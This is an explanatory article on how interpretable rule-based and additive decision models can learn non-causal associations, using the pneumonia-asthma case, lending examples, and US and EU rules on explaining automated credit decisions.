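# Keeping readable machine-learned decision systems from relying on non-causal relationships

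## How rule-based decision systems learn from data

A rule-based system is a computer program that produces its output from if-then rules or weighted rules that a person can read. Doctors use small rule-based systems to estimate a patient's risk of serious illness, and criminal courts use them to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Human experts supplied all the content of the earliest systems. Many later systems learn some or all of their content from records of past cases, so they can pick up relationships that hold in the records but are not causal. A system that has learned such a relationship still shows a clear reason for each decision, even though the reason is bad.

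### Expert systems and where learning enters

An expert system has two main parts, a knowledge base of facts and rules about a subject and an inference engine that applies the rules to the case at hand. In the simplest version, every fact is either true or false and every rule has the form "if A and B, then C". In forward chaining, the engine finds the rules whose conditions hold, marks their conclusions as true, and repeats the process, since a new conclusion may satisfy the conditions of another rule. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a question, such as which organism is causing an infection, and works back through the rules to the data that would answer it.

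Dendral, a program begun by a group at Stanford in the mid-1960s, worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. In *DENDRAL*, its builders, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), describe it as the first program with a separate knowledge base that people could edit without changing the rest of the code. Mycin grew out of Dendral in the 1970s. According to the project's own history, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, it advised physicians on diagnosing infections and choosing drugs to treat them, mostly by backward chaining.

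One of Mycin's rules applies to patients with bacterial meningitis who are taking corticosteroids, when only circumstantial evidence is available. It concludes with strength 0.4 that *E. coli* may be a cause, and with strength 0.2 that *Klebsiella* may be. Experts set those strengths by judgement. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes an attempt to teach medical students from these rules, which was difficult because the knowledge base did not contain the reasons behind them. For instance, a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight leaves out the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bone and blackens the permanent teeth. Even though people wrote every rule by hand, the if-then form did not show whether a rule was causal. Clancey found that some rules went from a cause to its effect, some went from a symptom back to the disease,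 and others rested on a definition or on an association whose mechanism nobody understood.

People can write the rules of a decision system and use data only to set how much each input to a rule counts. *Expert System Gradient Descent Style Training* (Straub, 2021) proposes this design and gives loan screening as one of the areas where it is needed. The system is a rule-fact network, whose nodes are named facts with values from 0 to 1 and whose links are rules that each compute one fact from two others. Each rule has a learned weight for each input fact, which sets how much that fact counts within the rule. Both weights lie between 0 and 1, and they add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights by passing a share of each error back to the rules that contributed to it, but it does not change the rules themselves.

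An algorithm can also pick the rules. Since the 1980s, the main way to learn a decision tree has been to choose one test that separates the past cases well, split the cases by it, repeat this within each group, and trim the tree at the end. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that this method never goes back to fix a bad early choice. Newer algorithms search for the tree with the best balance of accuracy and size. On one classic test problem, the older method produced a tree with 16 end points that was right on 69 percent of new cases, while a newer one produced a tree with 9 end points that was right on 73 percent. With both methods, people decide little beyond which inputs to offer and how large the tree may grow.

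### Three readable forms

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default, that is, fail to repay. One applicant spends 45 percent of income on debt payments and missed one payment last year. (All the figures for this lender are invented.)

A weighted rule combines facts that have values from 0 to 1. On the lender's scale, the applicant has a value of 0.8 for "heavy debt" and 0.5 for "missed payments". The rule weights heavy debt at 0.7 and missed payments at 0.3, so the fact "likely to default" has the value 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. The lender refuses this application because it refuses any with a value above 0.6.

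A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of tests. The lender's tree first checks whether debt payments exceed 40 percent of income. If not, the lender approves the loan. Otherwise, the tree checks for a missed payment in the past year, and the lender refuses applicants who have one. Our applicant meets both conditions and is refused. Each path through a tree is a conjunction, a rule whose conditions must all hold, such as "if debt payments exceed 40 percent of income and the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse". People also use such rules without a tree. In a rule list, the system tries the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. In a rule set, order doesn't matter, and the system makes a positive prediction if any rule matches.

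An additive model produces a score that is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, sometimes with a few pairwise terms. The lender's version has steps for curves. Debt payments add nothing below 20 percent of income, 2 points from 20 to 40 percent, and 5 points above that; one missed payment adds 3 points and two or more add 4. The lender refuses at 7 points, and our applicant has 8. In general notation the model is

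g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

where E[y] is the expected outcome (for a loan, the probability of default), β₀ is a starting value, each f is the curve for one input x, and g is a fixed function that converts the probability to the scale on which the curves add up.

When the points are small whole numbers, a person can add them up without a computer. Rudin and colleagues reproduce a screening score for sleep apnoea that gives 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if it is at least 40, and minus 6 for being female. Anyone with more than 1 point screens positive. A woman of 62 with normal blood pressure and weight scores minus 2 and screens negative. If she had high blood pressure, she would score 2 and might need to come in for a test.

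The forms differ in what they can express. In the lender's tree, a missed payment matters only for applicants with heavy debt, but in the additive score it adds 3 points regardless of debt. Trees suit problems where inputs act in combination, while additive models suit inputs that vary smoothly, such as age or blood pressure.

### What training rewards

Training means choosing the weights, tests or curves that make the fewest or smallest mistakes on past cases. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the standard definition. For n past cases, each with inputs xᵢ and a known outcome yᵢ, the training error of a model f is

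(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss measures how wrong one prediction is compared with what really happened, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Most learning methods work by making the average loss small.

Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 loans, 100 of which ended in default. A model that predicts repayment for everybody makes 100 mistakes. A test on debt payments might reduce that to 80. The records also show whether a collection agency telephoned the borrower, and a test on those calls might reduce the mistakes to 10. An algorithm that minimises training error will choose the test on calls, because the formula includes only inputs, outcomes and mistakes, and doesn't account for why an input is associated with the outcome.

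Rudin and colleagues write the general problem of training a readable model as average loss plus a penalty for being hard to read, with room for hard limits as well. The penalty may count the leaves of a tree or the inputs with a non-zero weight. Neither the penalty nor the limits separate causal relationships from non-causal ones. If anything, a tight limit on size makes the lender's problem worse, because a model with room for only one test uses the calls and leaves out debt.

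### A small causal diagram

Whether the telephone calls are a good basis for refusing a loan depends on how they came to accompany default. A causal diagram records this by drawing an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Four variables around the lender's outcome are enough for the basic vocabulary:

job loss → debt burden → default → collection calls

A second arrow runs from job loss directly to default. The last digit of the application number has no arrows to or from it.

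Debt burden is a *causal parent* of default, meaning it directly influences whether an applicant defaults. If the lender reduced an applicant's monthly payments, the chance of default would fall.

Job loss is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both an input and the outcome and so creates or distorts an association between them. Losing a job cuts income, which raises the share of income that goes to debt payments. It also leads to default in other ways, such as by using up savings, so it is a causal parent of default as well. As a result, people with heavy debt default more often than their debt alone would explain. If the application form has no question about job loss, the learned weight on debt reflects the whole difference and overstates how much lower payments would reduce defaults.

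Collection calls are an *effect of the outcome*, a variable that the outcome influences. Some papers call such a variable anti-causal. Stopping the calls would not cause any loans to be repaid. The application number is unrelated to default, so any association between them in the records is due to chance.

A *non-causal relationship*, which many papers call spurious, is an association between an input and the outcome that does not come from the input's effect on the outcome. The term covers the associations with the telephone calls and the lucky digit, and the part of the debt association that job loss produces.

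A confounder can create an association between two things when neither influences the other. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* illustrates this with an imaginary population in which half the people exercise. Those who exercise never become overweight and never get heart disease. Among those who do not, a third become overweight and a third get heart disease, independently of each other. Heart disease affects 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of the population, but the rate among overweight people is 1/3, because none of them exercise. A system that learned from this population's records would correctly predict more heart disease in overweight people. But if an intervention made everyone overweight, the rate of heart disease would stay at 1/6. Exercise accounts for the whole association, since the rate among people who do not exercise is 1/3 whether or not they are overweight.

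A model can give a cause of the outcome very little weight when an effect of the outcome is also among its inputs. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. A cause varies at random with variance σ². The outcome equals the cause plus noise, also of variance σ², and an effect equals the outcome plus noise of variance 1. Least-squares regression, which minimises the average squared error, then gives the cause a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and the effect a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). When σ² is 10, the weights are 1/11 and 10/11. The cause gets a tenth of the effect's weight because the effect tracks the outcome more closely, even though each unit of change in the cause changes the outcome by one unit. When σ² is 20, the cause's weight falls to 1/21, although it still acts on the outcome in the same way.

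Reasoning from effects to causes is often sensible. Physicians infer diseases from symptoms, and some of Mycin's rules did the same. But this works only if the association holds when someone relies on it. A rule that depends on calls from a collection agency can't be used to assess a new loan application, because the agency has not yet had any reason to call.

Developers normally test a system on cases they kept out of training. This exposes the application number as a coincidence, because chance patterns seldom recur in new cases. It does not expose the problem with the telephone calls or the inflated weight on debt, because both associations are just as strong in held-out cases from the same records.

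Simple models can also fit non-causal associations. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns that complex models have more capacity to fit them, but that they can occur in every data set and model. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a more exact result for linear regression. Their conditions favour the right answer, since the model has the genuine input in full and the outcome depends only on that input and noise. A second input is merely correlated with the genuine one. To measure how much the model relies on the second input, they replace the genuine input with an independent draw and check whether the model's output still varies with the original outcome.

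Plain least squares shows no such reliance on average, but regularisation introduces it. Regularisation penalises large weights, and developers often add it because it tends to improve predictions on new cases. The proof uses a penalty on the square of each weight. Two correlated inputs with a weight of 0.5 each therefore incur half the penalty of one input with a weight of 1, so some of the weight moves to the irrelevant input. Bombari and Mondelli show that the amount of regularisation with the lowest error on new data from the same source lies in a range where this reliance is positive and increases with further regularisation. A developer who tunes the model for accuracy in the usual way will therefore end up with some of this reliance.

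### Readable by construction or explained afterwards

Weighted rules, small trees and additive scores are readable by construction, because a person reads the same thing that computes the decision. Another approach is to start with an opaque model, either too complicated for anyone to follow or secret because a company owns it, and add an explanation afterwards. The explanation may be a simpler model that imitates the opaque one, or a ranking of inputs by importance. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, use the term model-based interpretability for the first approach and post hoc interpretability for explanations added afterwards. They also separate predictive accuracy, how well a model fits the data, from descriptive accuracy, how well an explanation captures what the model has learned. With a small tree, the description can differ little from the model,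 but an explanation added afterwards can be wrong about the model even when the model's predictions are right.

Rudin and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that courts across the United States use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model in which race was an important variable, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race in ways not explained by age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues reject this inference because a variable can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original. It remains unclear how much COMPAS depends on race, since outsiders cannot see its formula.

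Rudin and colleagues conclude that high-stakes decisions should use models built to be readable wherever possible, and they deny that such models are generally less accurate. Murdoch and colleagues expect readable models to lose accuracy on complex data such as images. The disagreement matters less for loan files and most patient records, where each column already means something, because most learning methods predict about equally well on such tables, according to Rudin and colleagues.

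Neither approach shows whether an association is causal. Murdoch and colleagues note that interpretable machine learning generally describes non-causal relationships, which can at most suggest causes for researchers to test by other methods and by experiment. The lender's score shows that a missed payment adds 3 points, but not whether helping the applicant make that payment would have prevented a default.

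## Why a readable rule can still be wrong about causes

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh were looking for a model to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients they could safely treat at home. One program they tried learned if-then rules from hospital records, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule was easy to read and true of the records, but a doctor who followed it would have sent home patients who needed urgent care.

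### The pneumonia study

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia who stayed in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11 percent died in hospital. The records gave 46 findings from each patient's first 48 hours there, including age, blood pressure, X-ray results and whether the patient had asthma. None of the findings showed what treatment the patient received, and the records left out patients treated at home.

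The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. A typical rule predicted survival for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. The rule learner produced 738 rules, and a second program kept between 90 and 427 of them, depending on how heavily the team penalised missed deaths. When a patient matched conflicting rules, a weighted vote decided the prediction.

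In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) varied the penalty for missed deaths. When missed deaths and false alarms were penalized equally, the rules classed 99 percent of the test patients as low risk, and 422 of those patients died. When missed deaths were penalized 30 times as heavily, the rules classed 35 percent as low risk, and 15 of those died, which met the doctors' target of about 1 percent. However, a heavier penalty does not protect against the asthma rule, because it applies only to deaths in hospital, and asthmatics seldom died there.

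The 1997 paper does not mention the asthma rule. The story comes from Rich Caruana, who worked on the team's neural networks. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about the rule. They thought it was probably a true pattern, and added that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner.

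This is informed medical opinion, but the team could not check it against the 46 findings because none of them covered treatment. The database also used the same code for absent conditions and unrecorded ones. If staff failed to record asthma in some of the sickest patients, that would also have made asthmatics look healthier.

The asthma rule affected the choice between the other models. Caruana and colleagues compare them by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a bad outcome above a random patient without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The neural networks scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these patients, and 0.86 against 0.77 on a second set. The team still judged the networks too risky to use, because if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely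 had too, and nobody could inspect them for others like it. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually intensive care, and a network could then learn that pregnancy lowers the risk.

The team knew how to repair a network for asthma alone, for instance by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried about patterns they did not know about. They could have deleted the asthma rule from the rule learner's output, but the rules were less accurate than the networks. They chose logistic regression, an additive model in which each input has a single weight. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could correct that by changing one number. They gave up little accuracy on the first set of patients. Cooper and colleagues measured the death rate among patients each model predicted would survive, and the rates for all eight models were within one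 percentage point of each other.

### Predicting an outcome and choosing an action

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 percent of pneumonia patients with asthma would die without intensive care, compared with 10 percent of those without asthma. Hospitals send every asthmatic patient to intensive care, which cuts their death rate to 5 percent, and treat the others as usual. A model trained on the records correctly learns death rates of 5 percent for asthmatics and 10 percent for everyone else under this care. If doctors then use the model to decide who can go home, they send the asthmatics home first, and 20 percent of them die without intensive care.

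The model answered a different question from the one the doctors were asking. In the notation of causal inference, the two quantities are

P(death | asthma) = 5%

P(death | asthma, do(home)) = 20%

The first quantity, which ordinary training estimates, is the death rate among asthmatic patients under current practice. In the second, do(home) means that someone sends these patients home, whatever would have happened to them otherwise. Deciding where to treat a patient requires the second quantity and the matching figure for hospital care.

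The learned figure also depends on how many asthmatics receive intensive care. If that share is s, the records show a death rate of

s × 5% + (1 − s) × 20%

When s is two thirds, the rate is 10 percent and asthma seems to make no difference. Asthma seems to protect patients when s is higher and harm them when it is lower. Two hospitals could therefore learn opposite rules even if the disease and the treatment worked the same way in both.

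Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The most direct test would be to assign patients to home or hospital at random, but they ruled this out as unethical because some severely ill patients would end up at home. They instead proposed a trial that would give the model to some doctors and not others, and compare how their patients fared.

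Records that include patients treated at home only partly help. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used 2,287 newer cases, including some patients treated at home. Their best model, a neural network, recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients. Five of the 394 died or had another severe outcome. But doctors had treated 132 of them in hospital, and nobody knows how those 132 would have done at home. The researchers assumed that their outcomes would have been the same, and on that basis estimated savings of about $1.5 billion a year. They had some grounds for this because the model selected only patients at very low risk and took many other findings into account, but they conceded that their assumptions almost certainly did not hold exactly.

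The same problem affects risk scores in everyday use. Doctors in Britain use the QRISK score to estimate a patient's chance of developing cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, and guidelines tell them to consider a statin when that chance is above 10 percent. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2021) points out that this decision depends on the patient's risk without treatment. But some of the people in the data behind such scores start treatment after the prediction and before the outcome, which researchers call treatment drop-in. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, note that doctors who offer treatment to high-risk patients still implicitly read the score as the untreated risk. If the treatment works, a score built on such data will tend to underestimate the untreated risk of the people most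 likely to receive it.

Doctors also use risk scores to answer "what if" questions. They change an input, such as blood pressure, to the value they expect after treatment, and read the new score as the patient's future risk. *Making predictions under interventions* (2024) describes this practice as widespread and warns against relying on the result. In *Causal interpretation of clinical prediction models*, Sperrin, Lin and colleagues (2020) state the general position that neither the weights nor the predictions of such a model have a causal meaning, and that this is acceptable as long as people use the model only to predict.

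*From algorithms to action* (2024), which deals with models for cancer treatment, argues that larger datasets, more flexible algorithms and even accurate predictions for new patients do not ensure that a model is right about causes. Standard checks show only that a model is dependable as long as treatment policy stays the same, but these models are meant to change treatment. The alternative is prediction under intervention, which estimates what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. According to *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025), the ideal data for this come from randomised trials, and developers who use ordinary records must adjust for confounders.

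Whether the asthma pattern is an error therefore depends on how the model is used. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana describes the original pneumonia model as correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone bases treatment on it. In the invented example, an insurer with 100 asthmatic pneumonia patients should expect 5 deaths, not 20, as long as it doesn't change their treatment. If it stopped paying for intensive care because the death rate was low, it would be changing the treatment and should expect 20 deaths.

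Suppose a lender has always required a guarantor from applicants with unstable jobs, and their loans default less often as a result. A model trained on the lender's loans associates unstable jobs with lower risk. If the lender then stops requiring guarantors from these applicants because the model rates them as low risk, it removes what kept their default rate low.

### What "spurious" means

Many papers would call the asthma pattern a spurious correlation, but they use the term in several ways. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) examined 287 machine-learning papers on the subject. Only 12, or 4 percent, used a causal definition. The most common concern was that a correlation would not hold in new data (126 papers). Other concerns were that it had no relevance to the task (104), that it could cause harm (80), and that a human would not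 use it (53). Some papers raised more than one concern.

In easy cases most of the meanings agree. Bell and Wang describe a model meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. It had learned to rely on a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, in a position that varied slightly from hospital to hospital. The token does not cause pneumonia, a hospital that places it differently will get wrong answers, no radiologist would use it for diagnosis, and a missed case could harm a patient.

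Sampling error is a different kind of fault, in which the association exists only in the cases that someone happened to collect. The token is not an example of it. In the additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia records, the risk of death falls after age 100. They suspect that this drop is not real, because the data contain very few patients over 95. A larger sample from the same hospitals would probably remove the drop, but it would confirm the asthma pattern.

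The other meanings come apart in harder cases. None of the four associations below is due to sampling error.

| Association | Non-causal? | Changes between settings? | Irrelevant in human eyes? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and surviving pneumonia | Not clearly | Yes, if care differs | No | In treatment decisions |
| Fever and having pneumonia | Yes, in this direction | Sometimes | No | Not usually |
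| Chemotherapy and returning to hospital | Mostly | Yes, if prescribing differs | No | If doctors withhold drugs to lower the score |
| Bright nights and large tides | Yes | Hardly | Opinions differ | No |

The asthma pattern is hard to classify as non-causal. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also leads doctors to give intensive care, which makes pneumonia less dangerous. In the invented figures, the first effect adds 10 percentage points to the risk of death and the second subtracts 15, so under current practice asthma lowers the risk by 5 points. This lower risk misleads doctors who are deciding whether to send a patient home, because it includes the benefit of intensive care that the patient would not receive there. Someone who checked only whether the input influences the outcome would accept the rule.

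Fever is an effect of pneumonia, just as the collection calls were an effect of the outcome in the lender's case, so a model that predicts pneumonia from fever relies on a non-causal association. Doctors are still right to use fever in diagnosis, although the association can weaken where patients take fever-reducing drugs before seeing a doctor.

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, treat effects of the outcome as the reliable inputs. They define a correlation as spurious if it fails under the shifts that occur naturally between datasets, and say that such correlations often come from confounders. In their experiments, two labels, A and B, produce the data, and A influences B. They want a model to predict A from the traces A leaves in the data. A model that uses the traces of B instead fails once something other than A sets the value of B. Under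 their definition, whether an input causes the outcome matters less than whether the correlation between them holds under such shifts.

Treatments recorded before the outcome cause more trouble, because a treatment can reduce the risk of an outcome and still be associated with a higher risk. Suppose a drug halves the chance that a patient returns to hospital, and doctors give it only to patients who would otherwise have a 60 percent chance of returning. The treated patients then return 30 percent of the time. If patients who don't need the drug return 10 percent of the time, a model learns that the drug is associated with three times the risk.

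Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The model gave one patient a probability of about 93 percent. The six largest contributions all came from drugs the patient had received during the last visit, mostly for cancer and its side effects, and together they multiplied the odds of a return by more than four. This association probably arose because the cancer was not responding to treatment. The model does not include that explanation, and the researchers leave it to medical experts to provide one. A hospital could sensibly use the score to arrange follow-up visits, but not to decide whether to stop the drugs.

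Even the decision to run a test carries information. In *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) tried to predict 128 diagnoses from 13 regular measurements, using data from 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit. A neural network that received only the pattern of which measurements staff had taken, without the results, reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.84. One that received the results reached 0.86, and ranking the diagnoses by how common they are gave 0.71. Taking a measurement does not cause disease, but staff choose what to measure partly because of what they already suspect, so the model is relying on their judgement. Lipton and colleagues point out that doctors also draw on knowledge of past care, but they warn that using a model may change what staff do and so make its predictions less accurate.

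Bell and Wang give the example of tides. The phase of the moon affects both the size of the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict tides fairly well from brightness. The association is not causal, because adding floodlights would not change the tides. It is still useful to someone who only wants a forecast, because the moon's cycle is unlikely to change. A test that compares one coast with another would give no reason to reject the association, as long as clouds and street lamps did not interfere.

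A stable association can also do harm. Bell and Wang give the example of systems that detect abusive messages online. Abuse often targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups are associated with abuse, and probably will be in new data too. A system that relies on this association flags harmless messages that contain words such as "gay" or "lesbian". By contrast, researchers often call the link between blond hair and women in a popular set of celebrity photographs spurious because it involves gender, but Bell and Wang think it is unlikely to do significant harm.

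Testing a rule on data from other places can expose associations that change between settings, which testing it on held-out cases from the same records cannot. Neither test shows what would happen if someone acted on the rule's prediction. Finding that out takes an experiment or well-founded knowledge of how the association arises. Whether a use is harmful or unlawful depends on the decision and the people it affects.

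### What reading a rule reveals

A reader of the asthma rule could see that the program treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. This was enough for the Pittsburgh team to notice the problem and ask the doctors about it, which they could not have done with the neural networks. In an additive model, a reader can also see how much each input raises or lowers the score.

Reading a model shows only what that particular model has learned. According to Caruana, the rule learner produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. About two decades later, the additive model trained on the same patients showed that both were also associated with a lower risk of death, and he suspects that the neural networks of the 1990s had learned this too. Reading every rule would not have revealed these patterns. A single rule also does not settle the prediction for a patient. An asthmatic patient with very low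 blood pressure might match one rule that predicts low risk and another that predicts high risk, and the reader would need to know the strength of both to work out the result.

A rule also doesn't show why its association holds. The asthma rule would have looked the same if asthma protected the lungs, if intensive care saved the patients, or if hospitals had failed to record asthma in people who died. The same problem affects the additive model's age curve, in which the risk of death jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might come from retirement and a change of health insurance, and that the second might come from doctors treating very old patients differently or be an artefact of the model. The curve is consistent with all of these explanations. Retraining the model with an input added or removed could also change the curve's shape.

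The team questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted what doctors know. A misleading rule is harder to catch when it points in the expected direction. In the invented example, if only half of the asthmatic patients received intensive care, 12.5 percent of all asthmatic patients would die, compared with 10 percent of other patients. A rule based on these records that asthma slightly raises the risk would seem sensible to doctors, but 20 percent of asthmatic patients would die if they were all sent home.

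## What it takes to defend an automated decision

A doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because of the Pittsburgh rule could have explained the decision honestly, but could not have defended it. Straub calls decisions like this, which follow from non-causal associations, "indefensible". Straub also warns that a system may expose its designers and operators to legal liability if it learns correlations that anti-discrimination law forbids them to use. However, Straub's paper does not define "defensible", and others use the word more loosely. The NDSU Research Foundation's *Gradient Descent Training for Defensible Artificial Intelligence*, a page that offers Straub's method for licensing, describes a system as defensible because people can audit and understand each decision point.

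An auditor can understand every step of a decision that rests on a bad reason, and a reason that predicts well may be illegal to use. A stricter definition is that a decision is defensible if the people responsible for it can show its actual reasons and justify them as valid and lawful. Validity has two parts, because a reason can predict the outcome and still lead to the wrong action. The definition therefore contains four demands:

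- Truthfulness: the reason given is the reason the system used.
- Relevance: the reason is related to the outcome, so that knowing it improves predictions for new cases.
- Lawfulness: the law allows this kind of decision to rest on that reason.
- Effectiveness: acting on the reason does what the decision-maker intended.

Relevance depends on P(outcome | reason) and effectiveness on P(outcome | reason, do(action)), the two quantities that came apart in the pneumonia example.

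### How a decision can meet one demand and fail another

The lender's decision tree might refuse anyone whose application number ends in 7, because several past borrowers with such numbers happened to default. A refusal letter that gives the number as the reason is truthful, but the number has no bearing on whether the applicant will repay.

A letter can also give a relevant reason that the system did not use. Suppose the system refused an applicant because of heavy debt, but a clerk working from a standard list ticked "missed payments". Missed payments predict default, and a lender may lawfully consider them, but an applicant who disputes them is not addressing the debt that led to the refusal.

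In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled on a lender that had refused a man credit for an online purchase, using a score based partly on sex, native language, age and place of residence. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. The lender had taken the scores from payment statistics for each group, so its reasons were truthful and, on its figures, relevant. The tribunal still found unlawful discrimination, because the lender had judged the man by other people's behaviour without looking at his own finances.

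A reason can be true, relevant and lawful and still lead to a bad action. Suppose 20 in 100 customers who withdraw cash on a credit card later default, compared with 5 in 100 other customers. The lender cuts the credit limit from $3,000 to $2,500 for anyone who withdraws cash. Many of these customers were using the card to get through a bad month, and after the cut 35 in 100 default. If each customer who defaults owes the full limit, the lender's loss per 100 customers who withdraw cash rises from $60,000 (20 × $3,000) to $87,500 (35 × $2,500).

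An effective rule can even use a fact that looks irrelevant in the records. In the invented pneumonia figures, asthma seems to make no difference to the death rate when two thirds of asthmatic patients receive intensive care. But sending all of them to intensive care would halve their death rate.

### Credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 entitles people to know why a lender refused them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to give specific reasons, including the main ones. Saying that the applicant missed the passing score or did not meet internal standards is not enough. Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender that uses a scoring system must choose the reasons from the factors it actually scored, and may not leave out a main reason because it looks odd. The commentary gives the example of the age of a car, which a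 lender must disclose even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why it counted against the applicant. A lender can therefore meet this duty by truthfully reporting the factors it used, even if they have nothing to do with repayment.

Even with a readable score, a lender can truthfully explain a refusal in more than one way. Our applicant had 5 points for debt and 3 for a missed payment, and the lender refuses at 7. Among other methods, the commentary allows the lender to pick the main reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose those who just passed averaged 4.4 points for debt and 0.8 for missed payments. Our applicant scored 0.6 worse on debt and 2.2 worse on missed payments, so the missed payment comes first. If all applicants averaged 1.5 and 1.2, the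 gaps are 3.5 and 1.8, and debt comes first. With two inputs, the letter can list both. But the commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so in a score with thirty inputs, the choice of method can determine which ones the applicant hears about.

Regulation B lets a lender score an applicant's age directly only if its system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", and even then the lender may not count old age against anyone aged 62 or over. For a system to qualify, its developers must base it on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, build it to serve the lender's legitimate business interests, and validate it by accepted statistical methods. The lender must then revalidate it periodically and adjust it to keep its predictive power. A lender may still use a system that does not qualify,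 but can then consider age only where it bears on a specific element of creditworthiness.

Nothing in this definition concerns causes. The lender that required guarantors from applicants with unstable jobs could have built a system that met it and still rated those applicants as low risk. Revalidation would have exposed the mistake only after the lender dropped the guarantors and the loans went bad.

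Until July 2026, Regulation B also recognised liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face, with no intent to discriminate, puts a protected group at a disadvantage. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the provision dated from 1977 and had hardly changed since. The old commentary gave the example of a lender that set a minimum income for an overdraft, which would exclude more women and minority applicants. The lender could probably keep the minimum if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness for that amount of credit, and statistics could provide the evidence. But the lender could still lose if a less unequal rule would have served the same business need as well.

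The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this liability from Regulation B, which it writes, in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported that the bureau would no longer use statistical analyses of unequal effects under the act. The bureau says the act never covered unequal effects, while NCLC counters that Congress, courts and regulators had treated it as covering them for 50 years. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. The bureau's summary, reproduced in Congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lists only two other subjects of the amendments, the discouragement of applicants and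 special-purpose credit programmes, and so does not list the duty to give reasons or the standard for scoring systems.

Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this act allows claims over unequal effects. Under that ruling, a borrower who sues has to show that the lender's rule caused the disparity between groups, but the lender does not have to show that the factor in its rule causes defaults.

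### Credit and automated decisions in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 22, an organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can request human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), a December 2023 ruling extended these rules to credit agencies' scores when lenders rely heavily on them.

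Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR also gives people a right to an explanation, because the phrase appears only in recital 71 of its non-binding preamble. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that some scholars saw no such right, while Selbst and Powles argued in 2017 that the binding rights together made explanations necessary in practice.

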